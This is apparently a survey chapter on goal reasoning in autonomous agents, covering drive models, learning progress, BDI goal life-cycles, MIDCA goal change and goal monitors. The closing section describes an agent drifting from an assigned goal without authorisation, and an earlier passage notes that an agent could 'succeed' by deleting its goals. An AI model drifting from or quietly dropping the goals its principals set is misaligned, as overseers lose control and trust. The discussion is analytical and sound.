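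Suppose the exploring robot has an energy deficit of 0.8 and a charger some distance away, which gives a stimulus of 0.5. Its energy drive is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Its curiosity deficit is only 0.5, but an open door to an unexplored room gives a stimulus of 0.9, so its curiosity drive is 0.45. If the strongest drive determines the goal, the robot explores. If nothing else changes, it keeps exploring until its energy deficit passes 0.9. If it comes across another charger and the energy stimulus rises to 0.9, its energy drive rises to 0.72 and it recharges at once, although its battery is no emptier than before.

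Multiplying the two numbers causes trouble when there is no opportunity at all. With no charger in sight, the stimulus could be zero, and so would the energy drive, however empty the battery was. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, give a formula for hunger that avoids this:

ds_food = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit).

If the robot used this formula for energy, an almost empty battery would produce a drive of about 0.285 even with no charger in sight. That is still weaker than its curiosity, so the robot would keep exploring until it shut down. The designer could prevent this by giving curiosity less weight, since the general formula multiplies each drive by a gain and adds a baseline.

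CLARION then converts drives into goals. The strength of a goal g is

gs_g = Σ_d relevance_(d→g) × ds_d,

where relevance measures how much the goal would serve each drive. This allows compromises. Suppose exploring the corridor that leads to the charger has a relevance of 0.6 to energy and 0.7 to curiosity. Its strength is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.555. That beats both recharging (0.40) and exploring the new room (0.45), if each of those serves only its own drive.

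In Gomez and Sun's version, the agent picks a goal at random with a probability proportional to e^(gs/τ), so the strongest goal isn't always chosen. The temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. With only the original two goals and τ = 0.1, the robot would explore 62 percent of the time and recharge the other 38 percent. This randomness is useful for modelling people, who don't always make the same choice, but it is harder to justify in a robot with a failing battery.

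The slides by Wilson and colleagues also describe a bonus for the current goal, which stops the agent from switching back and forth between goals. The bonus needs careful tuning. In the first example, a bonus of 0.05 would raise the strength of exploring to 0.50, a level the energy drive would not reach until the battery was flat.

Drives also affect how CLARION reasons. It can follow explicit rules, which takes effort, or rely on trained habits stored in a neural network. In Gomez and Sun's model, explicit reasoning is worthwhile only if the value of satisfying the drives exceeds a fixed effort penalty of 0.16. With their settings, this value is 0.63 for an agent with a fresh drive to achieve something, so the agent tends to reason explicitly. As the task satisfies the drive, the deficit shrinks, and once it falls below about 0.25, the agent tends to rely on habit.

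Gomez and Sun used this to simulate an experiment with 141 people. One of two groups had to ignore distracting words in a video, and both groups then took memory tests. That group scored slightly lower in both the experiment and the simulation, but neither difference was statistically significant, and Gomez and Sun weren't trying to match the exact scores. The result is at most weak evidence that people have drives of this kind.

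### Deciding what may interrupt

CLARION's formulas compare all the drives at once. An agent with many needs may not have time for that, because assessing a motive takes some of the attention it needs for planning. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes an agent in which many sources generate motives in parallel and a filter determines which of them can interrupt planning.

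Their example is a nursery for robot babies. A stationary machine called the nursemaid runs it from outside, while simple mobile robots called nannies report problems and carry out instructions. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of charge, become ill or injure one another if too many are in the same area. A signal reports each problem, and a simple rule sets the signal's intensity. For example, the low-battery signal gets stronger as the charge falls.

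This intensity determines the motive's insistence, its power to get the nursemaid's attention. The filter blocks motives whose insistence is below a threshold, which rises while the nursemaid is planning something urgent and important. Insistence is only a quick estimate of a motive's importance and urgency. Assessing them properly takes longer, and the filter exists to protect the time needed to do so. Beaudoin and Sloman also distinguish two kinds of urgency. One is the time left before a goal becomes impossible, as when someone has fifteen minutes to catch a train. The other is how much worse the result gets with delay, as when a student loses five points for each day an essay is late.

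In one scenario, the nursemaid learns that one area is overcrowded and that a baby has a low battery. It has a nanny move a baby out of the crowded area and then turns to the battery. While working on this, it notices that an older baby is missing, and the resulting motive is insistent enough to interrupt it. The nursemaid asks every nanny to report what it can see, sets itself a reminder to send out a search if the baby doesn't turn up, and goes back to the battery. It has the baby with the low battery taken to the recharging point and has another baby moved away to prevent overcrowding there. Meanwhile, it overlooks yet another baby that is also low on charge.

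Beaudoin and Sloman accept that a fast filter will make mistakes. Their rules could cause one, because the signal for a baby near a ditch depends on the baby's distance from the edge but not on its speed. A slow baby close to the edge therefore produces a more insistent signal than a fast one slightly farther away, even if the fast one will fall in first. They were still implementing the model when they described it, so their proposal explains what such an agent would have to do but provides no evidence of how well it would perform.

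### Needs that change how the agent thinks

In the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, an unmet need produces an urge, and the urge leads the agent to look for a goal that will satisfy it. Urges also influence the settings with which the agent perceives and plans. Joscha Bach developed an architecture called MicroPsi from this theory, and in a diagram of it Bach (2015) places four such settings beside the drives:

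- Arousal is how ready the agent is to act.
- Resolution is how much detail it considers when it perceives and plans.
- The selection threshold is how much stronger another motive must be to replace the current one.
- The securing rate is how often it checks its surroundings for changes.

When the exploring robot has only a few minutes of power left, its arousal rises and its resolution falls, so it settles for a rough plan to reach the charger instead of comparing every route. A higher selection threshold keeps an interesting open door from distracting it. With a full battery, it could plan in more detail and switch goals more easily. Rough planning saves time, but the plan may leave out the locked fire door.

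The selection threshold works much like Beaudoin and Sloman's filter, which controls what the agent thinks about. Their theory has no counterpart to resolution, which controls how carefully the agent thinks. Dörner, Schaub and Detje's *Das Leben von Ψ* describes an agent built on the theory that lives in a simulated landscape of 45 places, a much simpler world than an office building. Each place is made up of parts such as a pond, a cave or a hazel bush.

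### MADbot

Coddington, in *Motivations for MADbot*, used drives to give a Mars rover goals during periods when people on Earth can't reach it. The architecture has also controlled two small laboratory robots. Each drive, which Coddington calls a motivation, tracks a quantity and produces a goal when the quantity crosses a threshold. Four of the six motivations work as follows:

| What the rover tracks | Threshold | Goal |
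|---|---|---|
| Battery charge, initially 100 | Below 40 | Recharge |
| Time since the last panoramic image | Above 100 | Take another |
| Free storage, initially 30 | Below 10 | Send images to the lander |
| Distance since it last confirmed its position | Above 60 | Confirm its position |

Of the other two motivations, one produces a goal of reaching a safe state when an action fails, and the other starts a search for a better plan while the rover carries out a long action. The second is a rare case of a drive that leads to more thinking instead of a goal in the world.

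In Coddington's example, scientists ask a rover for images of two objects. By the time the rover has photographed the first, 116 units of time have passed, so it forms the goal of taking a panoramic image and adapts its plan. Later its charge falls to 30 and it forms the goal of recharging. Fixed thresholds have a weakness here. One action earlier, the rover was at a recharging point with exactly 40 units left, but it drove on because it forms the recharging goal only when its charge is below 40. It now needs 10 units to go back. In CLARION, the nearby charger would have strengthened the energy drive before the rover left.

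This version has a more serious problem, because its planner's model doesn't include the battery. The planner may put recharging at the end of a long plan, and the rover may run out of power first. Coddington therefore tried a second version, which replaces the separate drives for these four needs with thresholds in the planner's model that no plan may violate. Of three planners given this model, one found no plan, another ran for 30 minutes without finding one, and the third found a valid plan with unnecessary actions. The first two quickly found plans when the model included only one or two of the needs. The second version also has nothing to do once it has achieved the goals people have given it.

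Coddington proposes that the planner handle needs the rover must not neglect, such as power, and that drives handle those that can wait, such as new images. This seems sensible, but Coddington hadn't yet tested it. The researchers also hadn't built a way to choose between competing goals, which is the third problem Hawes lists.

### Curiosity and learning progress

Battery charge is easy to measure, but curiosity is harder to quantify. An agent that seeks improbable events can get stuck in front of a noisy television, as we saw with the measures of surprise. An agent can instead seek goals at which it is improving, which requires it to monitor its own abilities.

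Let P_t(g) be the probability that the agent achieves goal g after t episodes of training. Its learning progress on g is the improvement from k more episodes of practice:

LP(g) = P_(t+k)(g) − P_t(g).

The agent can't observe its future success rate, so it usually assumes that recent progress will continue and uses P_t(g) − P_(t−k)(g) instead. Many systems take the absolute value so that the agent also practices goals it is forgetting.

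Suppose a robot's success rate has risen from 0.95 to 0.96 at opening ordinary doors and from 0.30 to 0.50 at opening fire doors, and has stayed at 0 for walking through walls. If the robot chooses goals in proportion to these gains of 0.01, 0.20 and 0, it practises on fire doors about 95 percent of the time and spends little effort on walls. As it masters fire doors, its gains shrink and it practises on them less.

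An agent with thousands of goals has difficulty estimating its success rate on each one. Testing itself on every goal from time to time takes far too long. If it updates its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, it misses any improvement that came from practising another. Experts can group similar goals, but they may group them badly.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) trains a language-model agent to predict its own success. The model reads a description of a goal, and a small added network converts the model's internal representation of the goal into a probability of success. Training adjusts both the model and the network so that the predictions match the outcomes of recent episodes. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, the outcome for one goal also changes the predictions for related goals. MAGELLAN keeps earlier versions of the predictor and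 estimates learning progress on a goal as the difference between the old and new predictions.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Many goals are impossible because something they require is missing. Without water, for instance, the agent can't obtain the plants it needs to grow a lion. The agent used Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, and trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals. Of these goals, 80 percent were impossible, 16 percent involved only grasping an object, and 0.1 percent, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore.

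Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90 percent in every category of possible goals. The other such methods chose goals uniformly at random or updated their estimates only for goals the agent practised. A method with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the experts had put all the impossible goals in a separate group, which made them easy to avoid.

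The researchers also compared each method's predictions with the agent's actual success rate on goals it had never practised. The table gives the average error, where 0 is perfect.

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Practised goals only | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
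| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method's perfect score for carnivores is misleading. The method predicts failure for every unfamiliar goal, and its agent never learned to grow carnivores, so the prediction was always right.

In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was making rapid progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar and did about as well as the method with expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and the agent found new learnable goals sooner with the expert groups.

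MAGELLAN fits even a strict definition of metacognition fairly well, since it monitors the agent's competence and controls what the agent practises. But it chooses only from goals that the researchers supplied. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to real-world learning, because they used a small model in a controlled world.

### Are drives just rewards?

A sceptic could say that drives are just rewards. If a robot loses points for a flat battery and gains points for new rooms, it can learn both to recharge and to explore.

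Wilson and colleagues reply that the world doesn't supply rewards. When the robot reaches a charger, it enters a new state, and something inside the robot has to turn that state into a number. In CLARION, a module calculates the reward from the state, the goal and the active drives, so reaching a charger can produce a large reward when the battery is low and a very small one when it is full. This explains where rewards could come from, but a designer can get the same effect by including the battery level in the state and writing a reward function that depends on it.

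Beaudoin and Sloman have a deeper objection to using a single number, which is that people's motives often have no common scale. Someone may be unable to say how many friendships their health is worth, and someone who refuses to tolerate discrimination may not have given it a very large negative value. They add that people's preferences are inconsistent, which a common scale would not allow. This may well be true of people, but it isn't a good reason to build a robot with inconsistent preferences. A robot at a junction also has to choose a direction, whether or not its motives share a scale.

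The better case for drives is practical, because they produce separate goals that operators can read and delete more easily than parts of a reward function. Coddington's experiment also suggests that including every need in one planning problem could make it too hard for the planners of the time, though planners have since improved.

### Who chooses the drives?

Designers must also choose which drives an agent should have, and their choices can look arbitrary. CLARION's list includes honour, fairness and dominance as well as food and water. Its developers base the list on theories of human needs, which psychologists dispute. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach doubt that high-level motives, such as a need for achievement, directly cause behaviour. They think such motives emerge from simpler mental processes or are people's interpretations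 of those processes. If so, an engineer who gives a robot an achievement drive is copying a description of human behaviour rather than its cause.

The objection has less force for needs that follow from the agent's body and task. A rover without power can do nothing, whoever designed it. Coddington ranks the rover's needs by how serious the consequences of neglecting them would be. A flat battery is fatal and losing track of its position is nearly as bad, while a full storage device only means losing some old images.

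Designers can also compare drives by experiment. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, tested four motivation systems on a Lego robot and found that they led to different kinds of exploration. A designer can learn from such a test what each drive will make the robot do, but must still decide which behaviour is preferable.

When an agent uses learning progress to choose what to practise, nobody has to assign a value to each goal. But learning progress doesn't distinguish useful skills from harmful ones. A robot improving equally fast at opening doors and picking locks would practise both equally often, unless someone had left lock-picking off its list of goals.

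## How goals are adopted, suspended, changed and dropped

A drive or a surprising event can give an agent a new goal, but the agent also needs a way to decide how long to keep it. A delivery robot should not give up at the first locked door, but it should stop trying if nobody wants the parcel any more.

### Commitment

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. In the notation that Creel, Menzel and Ioerger use in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent x has φ as a persistent goal if three conditions hold:

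- CHOOSE(x, LATER φ): x has chosen that φ, which is false now, will be true later.
- BEL(x, ¬φ): x believes that φ is false now.
- BEFORE(BEL(x, φ) ∨ BEL(x, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER φ)): before x gives up this choice, it comes to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

Cohen and Levesque also let an agent hold a goal for a reason, such as the recipient's wish to have the parcel. The agent may then drop the goal if it comes to believe that the reason no longer applies.

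Suppose the delivery robot finds the fire door locked and gives up, although it knows the way through the hall. It believes neither that the parcel is in room 2 nor that the parcel can never get there, so delivering the parcel was not a persistent goal.

Suppose the robot never gives up. If it believes that the parcel has arrived, the second condition fails and it no longer has a persistent goal. If it believes that delivery is impossible, it can't keep choosing it, because in this theory an agent can choose only futures that it considers possible. A cancellation by the recipient doesn't imply either belief, so a robot with a plain persistent goal has to keep trying. The robot can stop if its goal depends on the recipient wanting the parcel.

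An agent can satisfy the definition and still pursue a goal it cannot achieve. For example, a robot whose model contains no locks can drive at the same locked door until its battery is flat, because it never comes to believe that delivery is impossible. The definition specifies what an agent may do given its beliefs, but not when it should change those beliefs. Designers therefore often add an explicit condition for giving up, such as three failed attempts.

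Creel and colleagues also discuss objections by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. Suppose the robot has a persistent goal that the lift be working again, but does nothing about it. Cohen and Levesque assume that agents don't keep such goals forever, so the robot must eventually drop this one. If it never comes to believe that the repair is impossible, it can drop the goal only once it believes that the lift works. If its beliefs about the lift are always correct at the time, the lift does work. The theory thus implies that somebody will repair the lift merely because the robot wants it repaired and has accurate beliefs.

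Creel and colleagues respond by adding the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever. An agent must eventually form a plan that it expects to work, unless it comes to believe that its goal is impossible. This removes the absurd conclusion, but designers have to build agents that satisfy the assumption, and the logic doesn't show how.

Singh also pointed out that, under this theory, an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An intention to push a door is a persistent goal of having just pushed it, and after one push the agent already believes it has done so. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each intended action to an outcome. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice wants a deeper cut the second time, so the two intentions differ.

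### The life-cycle of a goal

An agent with several goals needs more options than keeping a goal or dropping it. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, set out the states a goal can be in and the operations that move it between them. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and a BDI agent represents separately what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. Its goals can be in these states:

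- Pending: the agent has taken on the goal but is not yet working on it.
- Active: the agent is pursuing the goal, usually with a plan.
- Monitoring: the agent is checking a condition that it wants to keep true. Only maintenance goals can be in this state.
- Suspended: the agent has set the goal aside and may return to it.
- Aborting: the agent is cleaning up before it discards the goal.

| Operation | Achievement goal | Maintenance goal |
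|---|---|---|
| Consider | New → Pending | New → Pending |
| Activate | Pending → Active | Pending → Monitoring |
| Respond | Does not apply | Monitoring → Active |
| Suspend | Pending or Active → Suspended | Pending, Monitoring or Active → Suspended |
| Reconsider | Suspended → Pending | Suspended → Pending |
| Reactivate | Suspended → Active | Suspended or Active → Monitoring |
| Re-respond | Does not apply | Suspended → Active |
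| Abort | Clean up if necessary, then discard | Clean up if necessary, then discard |
| Drop | Discard at once | Discard at once |

Harland and colleagues write an achievement goal as achieve(κ, S, F), where κ is the condition for starting on the goal, S is the success condition and F is the failure condition. The agent drops the goal as soon as S or F becomes true. If a plan finishes without making S true, the agent looks for another plan.

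A maintenance goal, maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F), also has a condition C to protect and two achievement goals, R and P, that protect it. The agent adopts R if C has become false and P if it predicts that C will become false. In an example with a Mars rover, C is a charge of at least 10 percent. The rover adopts the goal of reaching 30 percent if its charge has fallen below that level, or 60 percent if it only predicts the fall. Once the rover has recharged, the maintenance goal returns to Monitoring instead of ending. With a good enough prediction, Coddington's rover might have recharged before it left the charging point.

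The delivery robot can have both kinds of goal at once, such as bringing a parcel to room 2 before the office closes and keeping its charge above 10 percent.

| Time | Event | Delivery goal | Battery goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The request arrives | Pending, then Active | Monitoring |
| 14:03 | The robot predicts that its charge will fall below 10 percent | Suspended | Active |
| 14:30 | The robot finishes recharging | Active | Monitoring |
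| 14:32 | The recipient cancels | Aborting | Monitoring |
| 14:35 | The robot has returned the parcel to the mail room | Discarded | Monitoring |

The robot suspends the delivery at 14:03 only because its designer wrote a rule to do so when the battery goal becomes active. Harland and colleagues do not limit the number of active goals, because a rover may be able to run several experiments in one place.

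When the robot resumes the delivery at 14:30, its old plan may no longer work, for example because a caretaker locked the fire door while the robot was charging. The designer can give the goal a procedure that checks the plan and either continues it or starts again.

The cancellation shows why aborting and dropping are separate operations. If the robot dropped the goal, it would stop at once with the parcel still on board, whereas aborting the goal lets it return the parcel first. But Harland and colleagues assume that clean-up never fails, and no operation applies to a goal in the Aborting state. If the battery ran low on the way back, the robot could not suspend the clean-up to recharge.

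Harland and colleagues also have the agent drop an achievement goal when it can't find a plan. They accept that a plan might turn up later, but suspending every such goal could leave the agent with a long list of suspended goals. This makes the agent less committed than Cohen and Levesque require, because it can lack a plan without believing that the goal is impossible.

*On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, illustrates an earlier version of the rules with three robots that look for survivors of an air crash. One robot, Alpha, suspends its search to help carry a survivor, then resumes it. Later it sets out to help another robot, Bravo, but aborts that goal when Bravo reports that the survivor is already at the base. At one point Alpha has 30 minutes of battery left and needs at least 15 to reach its search area, so it recharges before resuming its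 search. A prototype of about 700 lines of code ran this scenario successfully. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2017) later applied the approach to a document workflow. These demonstrations show that the rules work together, but they don't measure whether the rules improve an agent's performance. The rules also take the agent's decisions as given, so they specify what happens after Alpha decides to suspend its search but not when it should suspend it.

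### Six operations and the function β

In this life-cycle, a goal's status changes but its content doesn't. A suspended delivery to room 2 is still a delivery to room 2. The developers of the MIDCA architecture proposed a broader model in 2017, with six operations:

- Formulation creates a new pending goal.
- Selection chooses a goal to pursue from the pending ones.
- Change turns a goal into a similar one.
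- Monitoring checks that a goal is still useful.
- Delegation gives a goal to another agent.
- Achievement carries out actions to reach the goal.

They treat each operation as a transformation with preconditions and a result, much as a planner treats an action. The function β(s, g) → g′, described earlier, selects and applies a sequence of these transformations and updates the goal agenda, the set of all the agent's goals. The identity transformation leaves a goal unchanged. Insertion adds a goal without needing an existing one, so an agent can start with an empty agenda.

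An agent that uses β repeats three steps. Let sₖ be the state after k actions, gₖ the current goal and πₖ what remains of the plan:

1. gₖ₊₁ = β(sₖ, gₖ). The agent decides what to pursue.
2. πₖ₊₁ = replan(sₖ, gₖ₊₁, πₖ). It keeps, repairs or replaces its plan.
3. sₖ₊₁ = γ(sₖ, a), where a is the first action in πₖ₊₁. It acts, and removes a from the plan.

If β always chooses the identity, then β(s, g) = g in every state and the first step does nothing. In a classical world, each action has its predicted effect, so the old plan still works and the second step does nothing either. Only sₖ₊₁ = γ(sₖ, aₖ₊₁) remains, which is the execution of a classical plan from s₀ to a state that satisfies g.

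Under this model, an agent could succeed simply by deleting every goal on its agenda, because an empty plan would then achieve everything that was left. MIDCA's developers recognise this danger and advise caution in using goal operations, but they leave open how an agent should decide between changing its plan and changing its goal. Some limit has to come from outside the model, such as a score that falls when the agent weakens or drops a goal, or a rule about who may authorise a change.

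### Settling for a weaker tower

MIDCA's developers tested goal change in a world where the agent builds towers of blocks. A tower earns one point per block and one more for each joint cemented with mortar. A four-block tower has three joints, so it earns 7 points with mortar and 4 without.

The agent always starts with the goal of building mortared towers, but may not have enough mortar. If it has one piece and needs three, no plan can achieve its goal, so it changes stableOn(A, B), which requires mortar between two blocks, to on(A, B), which doesn't. The developers call this generalisation, because every pair of blocks that satisfies the old goal also satisfies the new one. Generalising all three joints lowers the score to 4, whereas generalising only two would use the one available piece and give a score of 5.

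The developers ran MIDCA 260 times, with and without goal change, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. The two versions scored the same when there was enough mortar. When mortar was scarce relative to the goals, the version that could change its goals scored higher, and the other version's score dropped to zero in the hardest cases.

The scoring rule explains most of this result. A tower of n blocks earns 2n − 1 points with mortar and n without, so an agent that settles for a plain tower always gets more than half the maximum, while one that insists on mortar it doesn't have gets nothing. The experiment shows that the mechanism works and that a weaker goal can be worth having, but it doesn't test whether an agent can judge when to settle for less, because settling was always right when mortar ran out. A planner that maximised points could also have chosen the plain tower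 without changing any goal.

### Changing the goal in the planner or above it

MIDCA could make this change in either of two places. One is its hierarchical planner, which follows expert-written methods. The expert can add a check to the method for building towers, so that the planner uses mortar if there is enough and otherwise stacks the blocks without it. The agent changes its goal while it plans, without losing time. But the expert has to anticipate each shortage and write the alternative into the methods.

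The other place is the meta-level, which reads a trace of the agent's reasoning:

1. The planner tries to find a plan for the mortared tower and fails.
2. The trace shows three selected goals and no plan. This violates an expectation that the planner will produce a plan for the goals it receives.
3. The meta-level adopts a goal of its own, which is for the agent to have an achievable goal.
4. Its plan for this has one step, to generalise the tower goal.
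5. The agent replaces the old goal with the new one, selects it and plans again.

This approach works with any planner that reports failure, and the planner's methods don't need to mention substitutes. Because the agent represents the change explicitly, it can also reason about it. It takes extra computation, though, because the planner has to fail first. In a small blocks world the planner may fail quickly, but one of the planners that Coddington tried on a rover's needs ran for 30 minutes without returning an answer. An agent that waits for its planner to fail would therefore also need a time limit.

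The 2017 experiment compared agents with and without goal change, but it did not compare these two ways of making the change. For a shortage that experts expect, such as running out of mortar, the check in the planner seems simpler. The meta-level is more useful when the same kind of change could help with many different tasks.

### Goal monitors

A goal can stop being worth pursuing while it is still achievable. In the cancelled delivery, for example, every action in the plan still works. A goal monitor tracks the conditions that make a goal worth pursuing and prompts the agent to reconsider the goal if they change. This gives the agent a practical way to hold a goal for a reason, as Cohen and Levesque describe.

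If a rule created the goal, the agent can monitor the conditions in the rule. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) deals with goals that come from an explanation, which may be wrong. In its example, the agent plays Steve, a character in a version of the game Minecraft. Steve is on his way to cut down a tree when his health suddenly drops. A skeleton with a bow may have shot him, or he may have set off an arrow trap. He can't see either one without looking in its direction.

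The agent creates a goal for each explanation, to get rid of the skeleton or to disarm the trap, and starts with the explanation it ranks highest. It also creates a monitor for each assumption. Each monitor links the assumption to its goal and works in a simple way:

- If the agent observes that the assumption is true, it switches to the linked goal.
- If the agent comes to believe that the assumption is false, it removes the linked goal. If it was pursuing that goal, it switches to another explanation's goal.
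- If no explanation is left, it stops trying to deal with the threat.

If Steve looks for a skeleton and finds none, he turns to the trap. A similar monitor could have helped the agent that blamed an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring, provided the agent had thought of wiring as a possible cause.

Dannenhauer and colleagues compared this agent with one that explained surprises but had no monitors and another that only followed its original plan. Steve had three lives and had to collect wood from seven trees on a 10-by-10 grid with five skeletons and up to six traps. Each agent faced the same 50 random problems at each level of difficulty, and its score depended on how many trees it harvested.

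With no traps, the two agents that explained surprises did about equally well, because both first guessed a skeleton and were right. As the number of traps grew, the agent with monitors did increasingly better than the one without, which kept hunting a skeleton that wasn't there and often died before it dealt with the trap. With six traps, the agent without monitors did slightly worse than the agent that ignored the attacks, so a wrong explanation can be worse than none if the agent never checks it.

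The agent knew the only two possible causes and could look to see which one it was. The monitors also respond only to whether an assumption is true or false, not to evidence that makes it more or less likely. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest adding probabilities, which would help an agent that can't observe the cause directly.

### Choosing when resources are short

Monitors and explanations can give an agent more goals than it has time to pursue. In *Case-based explanations and goal specific resource estimations* (2020), Gogineni, Kondrakunta and colleagues give their mine-clearing agent a rule for choosing among them. The agent discards the goals it lacks the resources to achieve, keeps those with the highest priority and picks the one of these that needs the fewest resources. It continues to monitor the others, and switches if one of equal or higher priority starts to need fewer resources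 than the current goal.

To estimate the effort needed to clear an area, the agent predicts how many mines it will meet, based on how often it has met them so far. To estimate the effort needed to pursue an enemy ship, it uses the distance and its own speed. In ten simulated scenarios, this agent generally brought more freight ships through safely than an agent that chose goals at random or one that ignored unexpected mines. As in the mine-clearing experiment described earlier, no agent could do much if the ships set out without delay. The agent that chose at random did worse with the longest delay than with a shorter one, because it spent some of the extra time chasing the enemy instead of clearing mines.

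The rule compares the resources that goals need only when the goals have equal priority. Suppose the delivery robot has 90 minutes left, one priority-5 parcel that would take the full 90 minutes to deliver, and ten priority-4 parcels that would take five minutes each. It would deliver the priority-5 parcel instead of the other ten. That is right if the parcel contains medicine, but not if the priorities are rough guesses.

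When something unexpected happens, an agent must also decide whether to deal with it or do something else. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2021), in *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*, studied this decision with a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle has 600 time steps to survey 25 cells of Gray's Reef, a marine sanctuary off the coast of Georgia, for hot spots where tagged fish gather. Fish called remoras can attach themselves to the vehicle, and each one halves its speed.

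In a first set of 300 trials per agent, the researchers compared vehicles that ignored remoras with vehicles that formed a goal to shake them off by gliding backward. They measured success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of hot spots found with the share of reported hot spots that were real. Forming these goals raised the score from 0.22–0.29 to 0.51–0.70, depending on the search method.

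It isn't always best to respond, however. Kondrakunta and colleagues added currents that carry the vehicle off course and blockades between cells. Their agent handles every anomaly in the same way:

1. It formulates a goal that would deal with the anomaly.
2. It selects the survey goal it would pursue next instead.
3. It works out which of its goals the anomaly affects.
4. If the anomaly affects the selected survey goal, the agent deals with the anomaly. Otherwise it gets on with the survey.

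A remora slows the vehicle everywhere, which affects every survey goal, so the agent removes it. A blockade affects only the cells behind it, so the agent surveys another cell.

The researchers compared this agent with one that always selected another survey goal and one that always dealt with the anomaly. All three used the same expert rules for searching. The area contained one hot spot, and each agent started from 100 different places. The reported scores imply these results:

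| Agent | Hot spot found, remoras and currents | False reports | Hot spot found, blockades added | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always selects another goal | 62 of 100 | 1 | 54 of 100 | 1 |
| Always deals with the anomaly | 67 of 100 | 8 | 65 of 100 | 5 |
| Checks which goals are affected | 84 of 100 | 1 | 79 of 100 | 2 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because an agent that reported no hot spots at all would still classify 24 of the 25 cells correctly, or 96 percent. Every agent scored 98 to 99 percent. Checking which goals are affected helps an agent find substantially more hot spots, at least if it can tell which goals those are.

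The rule does not depend on the time left. Kondrakunta and colleagues note that near the deadline, a slow vehicle may do better to survey one more cell than to spend its last minutes removing a remora. Under their rule, the vehicle would still remove the remora because the remora affects every goal.

Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022), in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations*, have the agent also consider its resources when managing its goals, and let it change goals as well as select and formulate them. The agent first estimates how much an anomaly threatens its goals and its own condition, and how often the anomaly is likely to recur. If any of these is high and the agent expects to achieve more than 85 percent of its goals with the resources it has, it formulates a goal in response. If all are low, it selects or changes a goal, putting crises first, then self-preservation, then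 ordinary tasks. If both options lead to the same type of goal, it takes the one that uses fewer resources.

In 300 trials of the survey and 2,000 of a building task with arson and theft, this agent achieved more of its goals than one that chose operations at random or one that ignored anomalies. Over time, its performance came close to that of an agent in a world without anomalies. The researchers didn't compare it with the 2021 rule, so the results don't show how much the extra factors help. They also suggest a rule that an agent without enough resources should delegate goals to another agent. This doesn't help a lone vehicle near its deadline, which still has to decide which goals to give up.

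## Keeping, drifting from and refusing assigned goals

An agent that can change its own goals can also change goals that people gave it. The goal operations described above don't specify who may authorise such a change, and observers often can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether anyone authorised it.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A sender tells the delivery robot to take a parcel to room 2, but at the end of the day the parcel isn't there. There are at least four possible explanations:

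- The robot interpreted the goal. The recipient had moved to room 5, so the robot took "room 2" to mean the recipient's office and delivered the parcel to the new one.
- The robot revised the goal with authority. It called the sender, who told it to use room 5.
- The robot refused the goal. The parcel was leaking, so the robot told the sender that it would not carry it through the building.
- The robot drifted from the goal. People in room 5 had thanked it all day for fast deliveries, and it gradually began to take everything there, although nobody had asked it to.

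| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | A fresh copy of the robot, with the same instruction and facts but no memory of the thanks, makes the same choice |
| Authorised revision | A record shows that someone entitled to change the goal did so before the robot changed course |
| Refusal | The robot announced its decision and its reason, and it would carry the parcel if the reason no longer applied |
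| Drift | Nobody authorised a change, and a fresh copy would go to room 2 |

The robot may also have gone to the wrong door by mistake, which would be a failure of skill rather than a change of goal. Its explanation is weak evidence, because a robot that had drifted from its goal could still describe what it did as an interpretation of that goal.

The distinctions are harder to draw for language-model agents, which routinely break a task into smaller goals and adjust them as they work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that this flexibility makes acceptable adaptation harder to tell apart from drift. Researchers also tend to report drift as a single overall score, and *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) points out that such a score can't show which kind of failure occurred.

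The authority of a change to an agent's goal depends on who requested it. Language-model agents receive nearly all their input as text, so developers train them to give text from some sources priority over others. The system prompt, which a developer or operator writes before the conversation starts, usually outranks the user's messages, and both outrank any email or web page the agent reads while working.

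### The case for letting agents revise goals

Instructions are incomplete because nobody can list every situation in advance. An operator who is always available can fill the gaps, so Aha considers goal reasoning relevant where the operator is sometimes unavailable. But an agent that fills a gap itself may misread the instruction's purpose. If the parcel contained supplies for room 2 and the name on it was only a contact, the robot should have left it in room 2.

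Circumstances also change after someone assigns a goal. An agent that changes the goal in response relies on its explanation of what happened, and the Minecraft experiment showed that a wrong explanation can be worse than having no explanation.

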